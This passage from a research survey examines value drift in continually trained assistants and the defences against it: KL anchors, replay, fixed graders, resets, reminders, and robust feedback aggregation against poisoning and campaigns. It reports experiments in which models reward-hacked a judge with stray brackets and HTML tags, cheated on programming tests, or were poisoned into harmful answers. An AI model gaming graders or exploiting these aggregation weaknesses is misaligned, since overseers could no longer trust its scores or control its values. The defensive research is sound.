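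Results from conversations can't supply that information, because the effect of feedback on weights depends on the training method. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, models' stances on climate change and family values shifted by different amounts under different training methods. A model in training may also receive only its users' ratings, without the arguments it would read in a conversation.

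A direct test would retrain a model for many rounds on simulated users with different values, then compare the changes in its values with those the averaging rule predicts. No such experiment seems to exist. *Value Dynamics* retrained models for many rounds, but usually with another language model as the only judge. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers gave a model a trait and then trained it in repeated cycles of direct preference optimisation, starting each cycle from the previous one's weights. The simulated users always preferred the newest answers. The title indicates that traits mostly did not grow from cycle to cycle across the training methods tested. Since these users all had the same preference, the experiment can't show how a model would combine conflicting ones.

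Theory offers some guidance about such loops. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a model that changes the data on which its developer retrains it. Suppose the data in each round reflect αs + γf(t), where s is what people would say without the model's influence, f(t) is the current model, and α and γ are the strengths of the two. If training minimises squared error with a penalty δ on large values, the next model is

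f(t+1) = (αs + γf(t)) / (1 + δ).

When γ is positive, the model converges to αs/(1 + δ − γ) if γ is less than 1 + δ. With α = 0.05, γ = 0.95 and no penalty, it settles at s, even though people's own views make up only a twentieth of each round's signal. If γ is 1.2, meaning that people's reactions exaggerate the model's current leaning, the model diverges unless the penalty exceeds 0.2. With a penalty of 0.5, it settles at a sixth of s, which is in the right direction but much too weak.

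Hardt assumes that the part of people's responses that doesn't depend on the model stays constant or settles over time. For values, this would require something like the two-way loop's users who have lasting preferences of their own. If the assistant gradually changed those preferences too, that part would change with the model, and retraining would no longer lead back to what people originally wanted.

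## Which anchors hold a model near its starting values?

Once an assistant has changed what its users want, their feedback can't lead it back to its original values. That requires an anchor, which pulls on the assistant from outside the feedback loop. In the averaging rule, an anchor with position a and strength κ is equivalent to a stubborn user whose position the developer chooses.

Suppose again that stubborn users at 1 supply a share s of the training signal and everyone else only follows the model. In the long run the followers reach the model's position and stop affecting it. The stubborn users still pull it up by ηs(1 − x) per update, and the anchor pulls it back by κ(x − a). The two pulls are equal when

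x* = (ηs + κa) / (ηs + κ).

With a = 0, η = 0.10 and κ = 0.01, the model settles at 0.09 if 1% of users are stubborn and at 0.50 if 10% are. Without the anchor, it would eventually reach 1 in both cases. The earlier formula for two opposed stubborn groups applies here because the anchor has the same effect as a 10% share of stubborn users at 0.

To hold the model near its starting values, the anchor's strength κ must be large compared with ηs, the update rate times the share of stubborn users. To keep the model within 0.05 of an anchor at 0, κ must be at least 19 times ηs. With a stubborn share of 10% and an update rate of 0.1, κ must be at least 0.19, nearly twice the update rate.

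An anchor that strong also resists changes that users have good reason to want, because the rule treats a campaign and a sound argument the same way. Suppose new evidence convinces every user that the right position is 0.80. The table shows where the model settles in that case and where it settles with a stubborn group. All results use a = 0 and η = 0.10.

| Anchor strength κ | 1% stubborn at 1 | 10% stubborn at 1 | All users fixed at 0.80 | All users prefer 0.80 but mostly conform |
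|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

At κ = 0.1 the anchor keeps the 10% group from moving the model far, but it also leaves the model only halfway to the position every user wants. In the last column, users have the same weak independence as in earlier examples, so each ends up about 5% of the way from the model's position to their own preference. A κ of 0.01 is then enough to keep the model at 0.26. The users end up at 0.28 and would appear content in a survey. The developer's choice of a has in effect set the positions of both the model and its users, so it matters a great deal who makes that choice.

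### A fixed reference model or a moving one

Research on forgetting gives some reason to hold a model close to its original version. Models trained on a new task often get worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained language models on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. The KL divergence between the new model and the original, measured on the new task, predicted how much the new model had forgotten. A fitted curve explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models, and 96% in a toy image-recognition task. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on example answers because it kept the model closer to the original for the same gain on the new task, even without a KL penalty.

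Safety training seems to fade in the same way. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), researchers trained models to be safe and then trained them further on school maths problems. The models' safety and helpfulness scores both fell as they moved away from their starting point.

A KL penalty limits this movement, but only if the reference model stays fixed. By the closed form given earlier, training sets the log-odds of an answer (the logarithm of its odds) to the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by τ. Suppose feedback favours the answer by the same amount in every round, and the gap divided by τ is 0.2. If L₀ is the original model's log-odds, then after n rounds

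fixed reference: L_n = L₀ + 0.2

moving reference, replaced after every update: L_n = L_(n−1) + 0.2 = L₀ + 0.2n.

The table shows the result for an answer that the original model gives 10% of the time.

| Rounds | Fixed reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 12% | 23% |
| 10 | 12% | 45% |
| 20 | 12% | 86% |

In the averaging rule, a moving reference amounts to setting the anchor a to the model's current position, so the anchor has no pull. The penalty still limits the size of each step, but not the total distance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing the reference i times has the same optimum as keeping the original one and dividing the penalty by i. With a round every five hours, the penalty would be about 20 times weaker after four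 days and about 1,750 times weaker after a year.

This calculation assumes that the push never weakens. If users instead want a certain level of a trait, drift stops at that level even with a moving reference, but that level may be far from the model's starting value.

Developers have practical reasons to move the reference. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposed doing so in preference training, either by periodically copying the current model into the reference or by gradually merging it in. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the penalty can dominate long training runs and nearly halt learning, so it periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a moving reference to prevent a single large drift while letting the model progress. Moving the reference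 can also produce much better results. In a summarisation test by Ackermann and colleagues, a small model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with a moving reference and 62% with a fixed one.

All of these projects were meant to change the model, not to preserve its values. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes runs in which the reward keeps rising while the model moves further from its reference and does worse on held-out tests. The reference in these runs was fixed, but the penalty for moving away from it was too weak. The paper recommends keeping the original reference and either strengthening the penalty or stopping training earlier.

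### Distance on which prompts?

Developers usually compute the KL penalty only on the prompts in the current round of training, so a model can stay close to its reference on those prompts and change on others. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, 2026) trained models that read both images and text on five tasks in a row, from medical questions to financial charts. For a model with 4 billion parameters, a KL penalty raised average accuracy after the last task from 48.5% to 52.2%. But across three model sizes, the penalty gave no consistent gain and made the models worse at learning new tasks.

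They prove that the relevant distance is the one on the old task's prompts. If rewards span a range B, answers are at most H tokens long and the average KL divergence per token on the old task is D, then the average reward on that task changes by at most

B √(HD/2).

For answers of 100 tokens, a divergence of 0.0002 per token guarantees that the reward changes by no more than a tenth of its range. For answers of 10,000 tokens, the divergence per token must be 100 times smaller to give the same guarantee.

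Shenfeld and colleagues' result seems to contradict this, since they predicted forgetting from the new task alone. Luo and colleagues reply that the distance on new prompts can substitute for the distance on old ones only if the prompts are similar enough. That condition probably fails for many questions of value. Most feedback to a coding agent is about code, and a penalty computed on it may do little to preserve how the agent responds to a user who hopes for reassurance.

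Averaging divergence over prompts can also hide a large change on a rare question. Suppose the question comes up in one prompt in 10,000, and the probability of one answer to it rises from 1% to 99%. That adds only 0.00045 to the average divergence. If the model opens all its answers with one of two phrases, and the split changes from 50–50 to 60–40, the average rises by 0.02, about 45 times as much.

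Luo and colleagues' own method protects weights instead of outputs. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most, assuming they matter most for that task, and penalises later changes to them. The 4-billion-parameter model finished at 67.3% with this method, compared with 55.9% for the best of the other reinforcement learning methods and 56.2% when the protected weights were chosen at random.

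The form of the penalty mattered just as much. Penalising the square of each change, instead of its absolute size, gave 57.4%. A simple case with one weight suggests why. Suppose feedback pushes the weight with a constant force g in every round, and the weight moves by d. Under a penalty of λd²/2, the best move is g/λ, which is small but never zero, so the moves add up over many rounds. Under a penalty of λ|d|, the weight doesn't move unless g is greater than λ.

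The method penalises changes from the previous checkpoint, not from the original model, so its reference point moves and only the threshold prevents weak pressure from accumulating. The threshold would also block a weak but legitimate preference that most users share. The experiments measured skills, and nobody seems to have tested whether protecting particular weights can preserve a value.

### Mixing in fixed examples

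A developer can also add the same examples of intended behaviour to every update, a technique known as replay. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains that this might be necessary because continual learning removes safety training's "last-mover advantage". Safety training used to come shortly before the developer froze the weights, so no later training could undo it. The daily character training that the essay suggests would restore part of this advantage. If one session a day moves the model 5% of the way back to a, and the model updates every five hours, this has about the same effect as κ = 0.01.

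The content of the examples determines where the anchor is. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two open models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn. Without protection, both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than before. The researchers then added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task and used them in two ways.

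Training Mistral-7B on the written answers, which refused harmful requests and complied with harmless ones, reduced its compliance with harmful requests to 51.1 percentage points below the original model's level, but refusals of harmless requests that looked suspicious rose by 53.4 points. Training it instead to reproduce the original model's output scores on the same examples left harmful compliance 5.4 points below the original level and raised mistaken refusals by only 5.1 points.

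Only the second method held the model near its starting position. The written answers were more cautious than that position and pulled the model well past it. Their effect was also far out of proportion to their number. If every example had pulled equally, κ would have been a tenth of η, but the task examples contained nothing about refusals and so did little to counter the pull. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, unrelated ratings failed to counteract poisoned ones for the same reason.

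Matching the original model on stored prompts also comes close to what Luo and colleagues' proof requires, because it measures how far the model has moved on the behaviour the developer wants to keep. The developer still has to think of that behaviour in advance. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado combined the two methods, task scores hardly changed, so those scores alone would not have revealed the extra refusals.

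### Written principles as a grader

A developer can write down principles and have another language model grade the assistant's answers against them, instead of using fixed examples. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant as "invariants". Reflection reinforces that identity by asking the model what it is, sometimes trying to talk it into being something else, and having a judge score the replies.

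In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how well a model keeps to the principles it was trained on when later training rewards it for breaking them. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems.

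| Model | Harmful answers after 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82% | about the same as the next row |
| Trained on the constitution | 60% | about the same as the original |
| Trained on the constitution, with the constitution still rewarded on other prompts | lower | 65% |

An effective anchor would lower the level at which the model settles. Here the constitution mostly delayed the change, and the runs were too short to show whether 65% was a final level. The continued reward covered only other prompts, and little of its effect carried over to the rewritten requests. The initial delay was the same when the constitution left out the rule against harm, so that rule didn't cause it. In a second experiment, which rewarded cheating on programming tests, mixing in the constitution reward did not reduce the cheating.

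Some effects of the training lasted. After learning to cheat on programming tasks, the constitution-trained models still cheated less than the original model on unrelated writing tasks. After learning to answer harmful requests, they lied only slightly more than before. An anchor may therefore work better against side effects of feedback than against the behaviour the feedback directly rewards.

A grader works as an anchor only if it stays the same. Suppose stubborn users at 1 supply 10% of the signal, β is 0.02, and the grader pulls with κ = 0.01, but the developer keeps retraining the grader on the assistant's recent conversations. If each retraining moves the grader 1% of the way to the model's position, the grader drifts along with the model. The model then ends at 1 instead of 0.50, and the grader only lengthens the half-life from 85 days to about 100. This can happen even if the written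 principles stay unchanged, because the model that interprets them changes.

A fixed grader has a different weakness, since the assistant can learn to fool it. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on school maths problems, with another small model as the judge. The models learned to raise their scores with stray brackets and HTML tags, even though the judge could see the correct answers. One 1.5-billion-parameter model's true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty, it rose to 55.5% instead. It reached 67.8% with the researchers' method, which steers training away from places where a small change in the model causes a large change in reward. A stronger judge would be harder to fool, but a developer who relies on a grader probably needs a second anchor to keep the model where the grader's scores are reliable.

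### Slowing, resetting and undoing updates

Without an anchor, slower updates only delay capture. With an anchor of strength κ = 0.01 and 10% of users stubborn, halving the update rate η from 0.10 to 0.05 also lowers the model's final position from 0.50 to 0.33. Acemoglu and colleagues' speed threshold suggests that slower updates may also balance groups of users more fairly.

A developer can also slow learning selectively by leaving out the examples that would change the model most. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each example in a harmless dataset would affect the weights. They then trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B on 3,000 examples each. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 2.1% of the time before training. Afterwards, they succeeded 5.8% of the time with examples that had a medium effect, 12.7%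 with random ones and 18.4% with those that had the strongest effect. When the researchers trained another model on four tasks in sequence, filtering kept the rate between 2.7% and 6.6%, compared with 16.6% for ordinary training.

The strongest examples were those where the model's own answer differed most from the target, so the filter resembles a confidence radius. Bach and colleagues found that these were mainly questions with short answers, which clashed with the model's wordy style. If feedback about values also differs sharply from the model's current answers, the filter could discard it no matter how many users agree with it.

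Scheduled resets go further by returning the model to its original weights. The best evidence for them is an exception to the main finding of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. When each cycle of preference training started from the previous cycle's weights and used them as the reference model, traits such as superstitious optimism grew, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle started from the original model, traits mostly didn't grow. They did in one case, with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, but the growth stopped after the second cycle. The starting weights and reference model changed together in these experiments, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

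After a reset, a model can quickly drift again because it learns from users whose values have already shifted. In the earlier example with a 10% stubborn share, no anchor and everyone else starting at 0.30, the model reaches about 0.68 after 85 days and the other users reach 0.65. If the developer then returns the model to 0.30, it is back at about 0.63 after 30 updates, or six days. A reset also discards anything useful the model has learned, unless the developer retrains it on the old feedback, which may bring back some of the drift.

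Rollback is a reset that developers use only after noticing a problem, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Checks before release can reduce the need for it, but they need a fixed standard too. If a test like Jackson and colleagues' check for regressions compares each version only with the previous one and allows any drop smaller than 0.01, a score can fall by nearly 0.20 over twenty releases that all pass the test. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also suggests learning algorithms that apply an update only after a monitor has approved the output it is based on, which would leave less to undo.

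### Reminders in the context

The easiest anchor to add is a short text in the conversation itself. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long working sessions with AI agents, most of them on software, and used one to test 23 models from ten organisations. At points along the session, they copied the conversation and used the copy to ask the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. A model that normally denies having preferences might now name one. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely answers kept to the usual assistant manner, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 higher or lower after the session text than after meaningless filler of the same length.

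The remedy was an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and showed it how to answer in a required format. This brought nearly all the models close to the top of the scale, and the researchers did not detect the effect fading over the stretches they tested. Compaction, in which software condenses a long conversation to save space, had almost no effect on its own, with an average change of −0.03 across 169 compactions.

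The reminder included a statement that the models had no aesthetic preferences, which nearly dictated the answers to questions about favourites. It also raised the scores of models that had hardly drifted. On other formatting tasks, a placebo text with the same structure worked just as well. Ding and colleagues conclude that the reminder resets the model's manner generally rather than correcting drift specifically. The measured size of the drift also depends on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, it averaged only 0.165 for one model, and judges disagreed about its direction.

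Other reminders have had smaller effects. Those that Dongre and colleagues used lowered Llama-3.1-8B's estimated equilibrium from 20.4 to 17.6.

A reminder can suppress drift that comes from the context, but its effect depends on the model's current weights. After training had rewarded harmful answers, Khursheed and colleagues tried giving their models the constitution again and starting the models' reasoning with a reminder of it. Neither brought the rate of harmful answers close to its earlier level. A fixed text in every conversation could be a useful anchor for an assistant that learns through shared memory, but it probably won't be enough if the weights drift.

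### Similar answers, different values

An anchor that keeps a model's answers close to the original may not preserve the values behind them. Khursheed and colleagues wrote versions of their constitution that gave different reasons for the same rules. When asked to explain their choices, models trained on one version cited the constitution itself, while models trained on another cited American interests. After the opposing training, their rates of harmful answers overlapped. A penalty based on those answers could hardly have distinguished the models, though they might behave differently when American interests conflict with avoiding harm.

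Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*) inserted short moral reflections into the text that models learn from before any assistant training. Some models saw the reflections from the beginning and others only near the end. The late group resisted attempts to elicit harmful answers at least as well as the early group. But in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, the early group put truthfulness and justice first, while the late group favoured learning and creativity, as models without the reflections did. An anchor based on resistance to harmful requests would not have detected this difference.

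Developers can't yet solve this problem by looking inside the model. Earlier research linked refusals to a single direction in a model's internal activity, so a developer might try to hold that direction fixed. But in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments with Mistral, training on written answers changed the direction more than matching the original outputs did, yet it produced far fewer harmful answers. The Llama model trained on written answers kept refusing in most cases even after the researchers removed the direction.

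## Which ways of combining feedback limit what a minority can do?

Suppose an assistant has a thousand users at 0.30 on a value question and fifty at 1.0. If everyone sends the same amount of feedback, the mean is 0.333 and the median, which is the position of the middle user, is 0.30. If each of the fifty sends twenty times as much feedback as each of the other users, they supply half of it and the mean rises to 0.65. Counting each user once brings the mean back to 0.333. An anchor resists every change in the same way, whereas rules such as taking the median or counting each user once limit a small group's influence before its feedback reaches the model, even if the group has good reasons for wanting a change.

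Statisticians compare rules for combining inputs by their breakdown point, the share of bad inputs a rule can tolerate before those inputs can move its result arbitrarily far. The mean has a breakdown point of zero because a single large enough input can move it any distance. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the inputs at each end and averages the rest, so it can tolerate that share of bad inputs. The median can tolerate any share below half.

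| Rule | Result with equal feedback | Result if the fifty send 20 times as much | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.333 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 10% at each end | 0.30 | 0.65 | 10% |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.65 | 50% |

The third column counts reactions rather than people, and the fifty users gave half of them. The median is 0.65 only because the reactions are evenly split, and one more from the fifty would raise it to 1.0.

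On a scale from 0 to 1, users with 5% of the weight can't move the mean by more than 0.05 at once. But small pushes add up when other users follow the model. With the earlier rates (η = 0.10 and β = 0.02) and no other source of opinions, the fifty would bring the model halfway to 1 in about six months under plain averaging. Using the median instead nearly stops this. If the thousand are spread evenly between 0.20 and 0.40, the fifty raise the median from 0.300 to 0.305. That shift shrinks as the thousand follow the model and their opinions move closer together, so everyone except the fifty ends up at about 0.304.

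### Counting people instead of reactions

The simplest protection is to cap how much any one user counts, which also makes an anchor more effective. With an anchor at 0.30 and κ = 0.01, the model in the example would settle at 0.88 if the fifty users supplied half the signal, but at 0.53 if a cap limited them to their 5% share.

A cap works only if each account belongs to a different person. If each of the fifty opens twenty accounts, the developer sees a thousand users at 1.0 and the mean returns to 0.65. The median and the trimmed mean fail in the same way because they also count accounts. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification. That would reduce users' privacy somewhat, and it would be hard to require registration for a free assistant.

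Some defences look for fake accounts in the feedback itself. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes one, FoolsGold, that checks for participants who send suspiciously similar updates. But a real community with a shared complaint would also send similar feedback, so it might lose its influence.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes testing the quality of each user's feedback instead. Users compare answers from two models, one of them known to be better, and their choices are used to estimate how much weight their feedback deserves. This should catch careless clicking, but it would probably miss a campaigner who judges answers well on every subject except the one the campaign is about.

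### Medians and trimmed means of updates

When a developer trains on feedback, the inputs are usually proposed changes to millions of weights. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied this case for data spread over many machines. Each machine works out how the weights should change to fit its own data and sends the changes to a central machine. Ordinary training averages them. Yin and colleagues instead take the median or trimmed mean separately for each weight. If m machines hold n examples each, and a share α of the machines may send anything at all, the error of the trimmed mean is roughly proportional to

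α/√n + 1/√(nm).

They show that no method can do substantially better for a standard class of training problems. With 10,000 users who each give 100 reactions, and 5% of them hostile, the two terms are 0.005 and 0.001. Adding more users shrinks only the second. The bound for the median has an extra term of 1/n, here 0.01, which makes the median a poor choice when each user gives little feedback. If everyone clicks only once and 60% click thumbs-up, the median is thumbs-up and the other 40% have no effect.

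These results assume that all honest machines draw their data from the same source and differ only by chance. Users with different values don't fit that assumption. Karimireddy and colleagues show that rare data can be ignored even without an attacker. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits, where half the examples were of one digit, a quarter of another, and so on down. With rules based on medians, the model learned only the two most common digits and never got above 75% accuracy, because the rules treated examples of the other eight digits as outliers.

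The worst-case error of rules that treat each weight separately also grows with the square root of the number of weights, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). With a million weights, it is about a thousand times the error of the best methods.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a milder rule, centred clipping, which keeps every update but limits how far each one can move the result. If v is the previous result and c the limit, an update further than c from v counts as if it were exactly c away in the same direction. In the opening example, with v = 0.30 and c = 0.10, the fifty users count as being at 0.40, and the mean is 0.305. In the digits test, the model trained with centred clipping learned the rare digits too. Unlike bounded confidence, centred clipping leaves distant users some influence, so a stubborn group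 can still capture the model eventually. The fifty would need about two and a half years to move the model halfway to 1, instead of six months.

### Small pushes that add up

A rule that examines each round separately can miss a small, steady bias. Suppose an honest user's feedback varies from round to round around 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and an attacker always sends 0.40. In any single round, 0.40 is only half a standard deviation above the honest mean, so a filter strict enough to remove it would also remove much of the honest feedback. Over 100 rounds, the honest variation mostly cancels out and the standard deviation of an honest user's average falls to 0.02, which puts the attacker's average five standard deviations too high. A developer can detect this only by keeping a record of each user's feedback.

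Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the problem affects every rule without such a record, including the median and the trimmed mean. If a rule gives the same result when participants swap names within a round, there are training problems on which its error never disappears, no matter how long training lasts. They propose that each participant send a running average of its updates, which reduces the noise in honest updates and makes steady hostile ones easier to detect. In tests on an image classifier trained by 25 machines, 5 or 11 of them hostile, combining this averaging with centred clipping brought accuracy close to that of training without attackers, even against attacks designed to hide in the noise.

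The proof requires the same participants to be hostile throughout. If the hostile participants could be different every round, no rule would work, so an attacker with a supply of new accounts could defeat the record. A record also doesn't distinguish an attacker from a user who is sincerely at 0.40. FLDetector, another defence named in *Compression Footprints*, flags participants whose updates don't fit their past behaviour. Stubborn users would pass that test easily, but people who had changed their minds might not.

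### Agreement between copies of an assistant

Copies of an assistant that share notes may have no central point where a developer can combine the notes. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analyses a rule for such networks. In each round, every member drops the F highest values it receives from its neighbours, or all those above its own value if there are fewer than F, and does the same at the lower end. It then averages the remaining values with its own. If at most F members misbehave, the other members' values stay within the range in which they started.

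Whether they also reach agreement depends on the network. For any two groups that don't overlap, either every member of one group or at least F + 1 members across both must have at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group. A member may drop F outside values, so it needs one more to be sure of keeping any. If only F members had enough outside neighbours, all of them might be misbehaving. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient when misbehaving members send everyone the same value. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) gives a simpler condition that is sufficient when each member has at most F misbehaving neighbours: in any two groups that don't overlap, at least one member must have at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside their own group.

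The rule can itself create lasting divisions between groups that have too little contact. In an example from LeBlanc and colleagues, eight members form two groups of four, and each member hears from everyone in their own group and two members of the other. With F = 2, each member drops both outside values as extreme, so the groups never agree, even though nobody is misbehaving.

If every copy of an assistant reads every other copy's notes, the condition holds as long as the bad copies are a minority, so 21 copies could tolerate ten bad ones. The guarantee assumes that the copies average numbers, but Pokharel and Dantu found that language models in discussion sometimes move outside their starting range even without an attacker.

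### Tests on language models

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested several of these rules on Llama-3.1-8B. Participants trained copies of the model on their own data and sent back only the changes to a small set of added weights. Some trained on harmful answers. The table shows how safely the combined model responded to harmful requests, with results for two sources of ordinary conversations. Another language model assigned the scores, and higher is safer.

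| Way of combining updates | Hostile participants | With LMSYS-Chat data | With WildChat data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | none | 76 | 54 |
| Plain averaging | 30% | 15 | 8 |
| Trimmed mean | 30% | 11 | 6 |
| Multi-Krum (averages the updates closest to their neighbours) | 30% | 21 | 4 |
| FoolsGold | 30% | 18 | 8 |
| Trained detector with a record for each participant | 30% | 66 | 55 |

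The standard rules gave almost no protection, even though well under half of the participants were hostile. Tao and colleagues explain that such rules often rely on honest updates being close together, which isn't true of this kind of training. With plain averaging, the harm was also out of proportion to the hostile share, as in the poisoning experiments. When 20% of participants were hostile, the LMSYS-Chat score fell from 76 to 21, whereas a proportional drop would have left it at about 61.

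The detector worked because Tao and colleagues had trained it beforehand on updates labelled harmful or harmless. Each participant was weighted by the detector's average output for that participant across the rounds. Such labels are fairly easy to make for harmful requests, but for a question like how blunt an assistant should be, a developer would have to decide which side was harmful before training the detector. The participants trained on example answers, so the results may not apply to ratings.

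### When misreporting doesn't pay

Some users might misreport their preferences to gain influence. If ten users prefer 0.30 and an eleventh prefers 0.40, an honest report from the eleventh gives a mean of 0.309, but a report of 1.0 gives 0.364, closer to the 0.40 that user wants. The median stays at 0.30 either way. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

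Training on ratings doesn't have this property. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that people who give feedback may act strategically once they understand the rule for combining it. In the earlier example with blunt, gentle and evasive answers, the gentle one won the Borda count although 60% of users ranked the blunt one first. The blunt answer would win if just over a fifth of all users, drawn from that 60%, falsely ranked evasive above gentle.

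Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two people. Suppose one cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, and B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on warmth. If both people are honest, A wins by a total of 1 to 3/4. If the first person pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it, warmth cancels out and B wins. The first person gains 1/4 and the second loses 1/2. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single strategic person can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

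Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that full protection can greatly reduce the total benefit. With k people, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable total. The proof uses a voting theorem under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter can be terrible for everyone else, and the two fixed options may both be useless.

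They get around this by assuming that a model can be adjusted on each quality independently, and by accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates how much each person values each quality, takes the median across people, and allows for uncertainty by planning for the worst plausible case. With d qualities and n comparisons from each person, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The shortfall from the best achievable benefit is at most about

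√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

Adding people improves the first term but worsens the second. To keep the second term constant with ten times as many people, each person would have to give a hundred times as much feedback. The developer must also know who gave each rating, and anonymous pools of ratings don't include this information.

The median ignores how much people care. In the earlier example of student grants, it would follow the eight students who gain a little from a short answer, not the two who gain a lot from a longer one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in ordinary training on ratings. If people can report only which answer they prefer, the training approaches a strategyproof rule. Letting them also express how strong their preference is creates the opportunity to manipulate, but it is also how a minority could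 show that it needs something badly.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for a weaker guarantee, that a group's influence stays in line with its size. For each answer, they find the smallest share of users who prefer it in any head-to-head comparison, then make the answer's probability proportional to that share. In the three-answer example, the shares are 0.6 for blunt, 0.4 for gentle and 0 for evasive, so the model is blunt 60% of the time and gentle 40%. These percentages match the shares of users who rank each answer first. If everyone who prefers the blunt answer falsely ranked evasive above gentle, the probability of a blunt answer would fall to 43%.

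In a test with film rankings, the average gain from manipulation was 0.061 under standard training on ratings and 0.0009 under one setting of the new method. The most proportional setting won 60% of comparisons against randomly chosen films, compared with 78% for standard training. Kim and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because no proportional rule can always choose an answer that beats every other one. They also trained a small language model with the method, but did not test whether it could be manipulated.

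When there are only two possible answers, proportional influence is the same as plain averaging. It preserves a minority's influence but removes the tipping point that amplifying the majority creates. Without that tipping point, a small stubborn group could slowly take over a model if the other users only follow the model.

### Approval across groups that usually disagree

Another approach is to accept a change only if groups that usually disagree both approve of it. X's Community Notes uses roughly this method to choose which fact-checking notes to show. Suppose 600 users belong to group A and 400 to group B, and 90% of A but only 10% of B approve of a new style of answer. Overall approval is 58%, so the style would pass under a simple majority rule but not under a rule that requires a majority in both groups. A style that 65% of A and 60% of B approve of would pass under either rule.

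A campaign must then win a majority in each group. Fifty fake members of B who approved of the first style would raise approval there only from 10% to 20%, and a majority would take more than 320. Blocking a change is easier, since 80 fake members of B would be enough to stop the second style. If fifty users counted as a separate group, 25 of them could veto any change. The rule therefore acts partly as an anchor on the assistant's existing behavior.

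Much depends on how the developer defines the groups. If the developer infers groups from past ratings, a patient campaign could imitate one group's ratings until its accounts counted as members. Minorities too small or scattered to form a group have no say of their own. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) makes the related criticism that consensus-based methods may under-represent marginalised groups.

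### When the minority is right or badly served

The fifty users at 1.0 could be an organised campaign, doctors who know that a popular reassuring answer is dangerous, or people with a disability whom the usual answers don't help. If all three groups would give the same feedback, any rule that uses only the feedback must treat them the same. This is the main objection to all the protections above, and refining the median or the trimmed mean can't remove it.

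Some methods assume that each comparison has a correct label. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable each person is and infers that label. This makes sense when people disagree because some of them misread an answer. But when people want different things, fitting a reward involves preference aggregation as well as estimation, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out. A person who regularly disagrees with the majority could then look unreliable just for having different values.

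Minorities also lose influence when nobody filters out their feedback. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on two groups of simulated users with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, its accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

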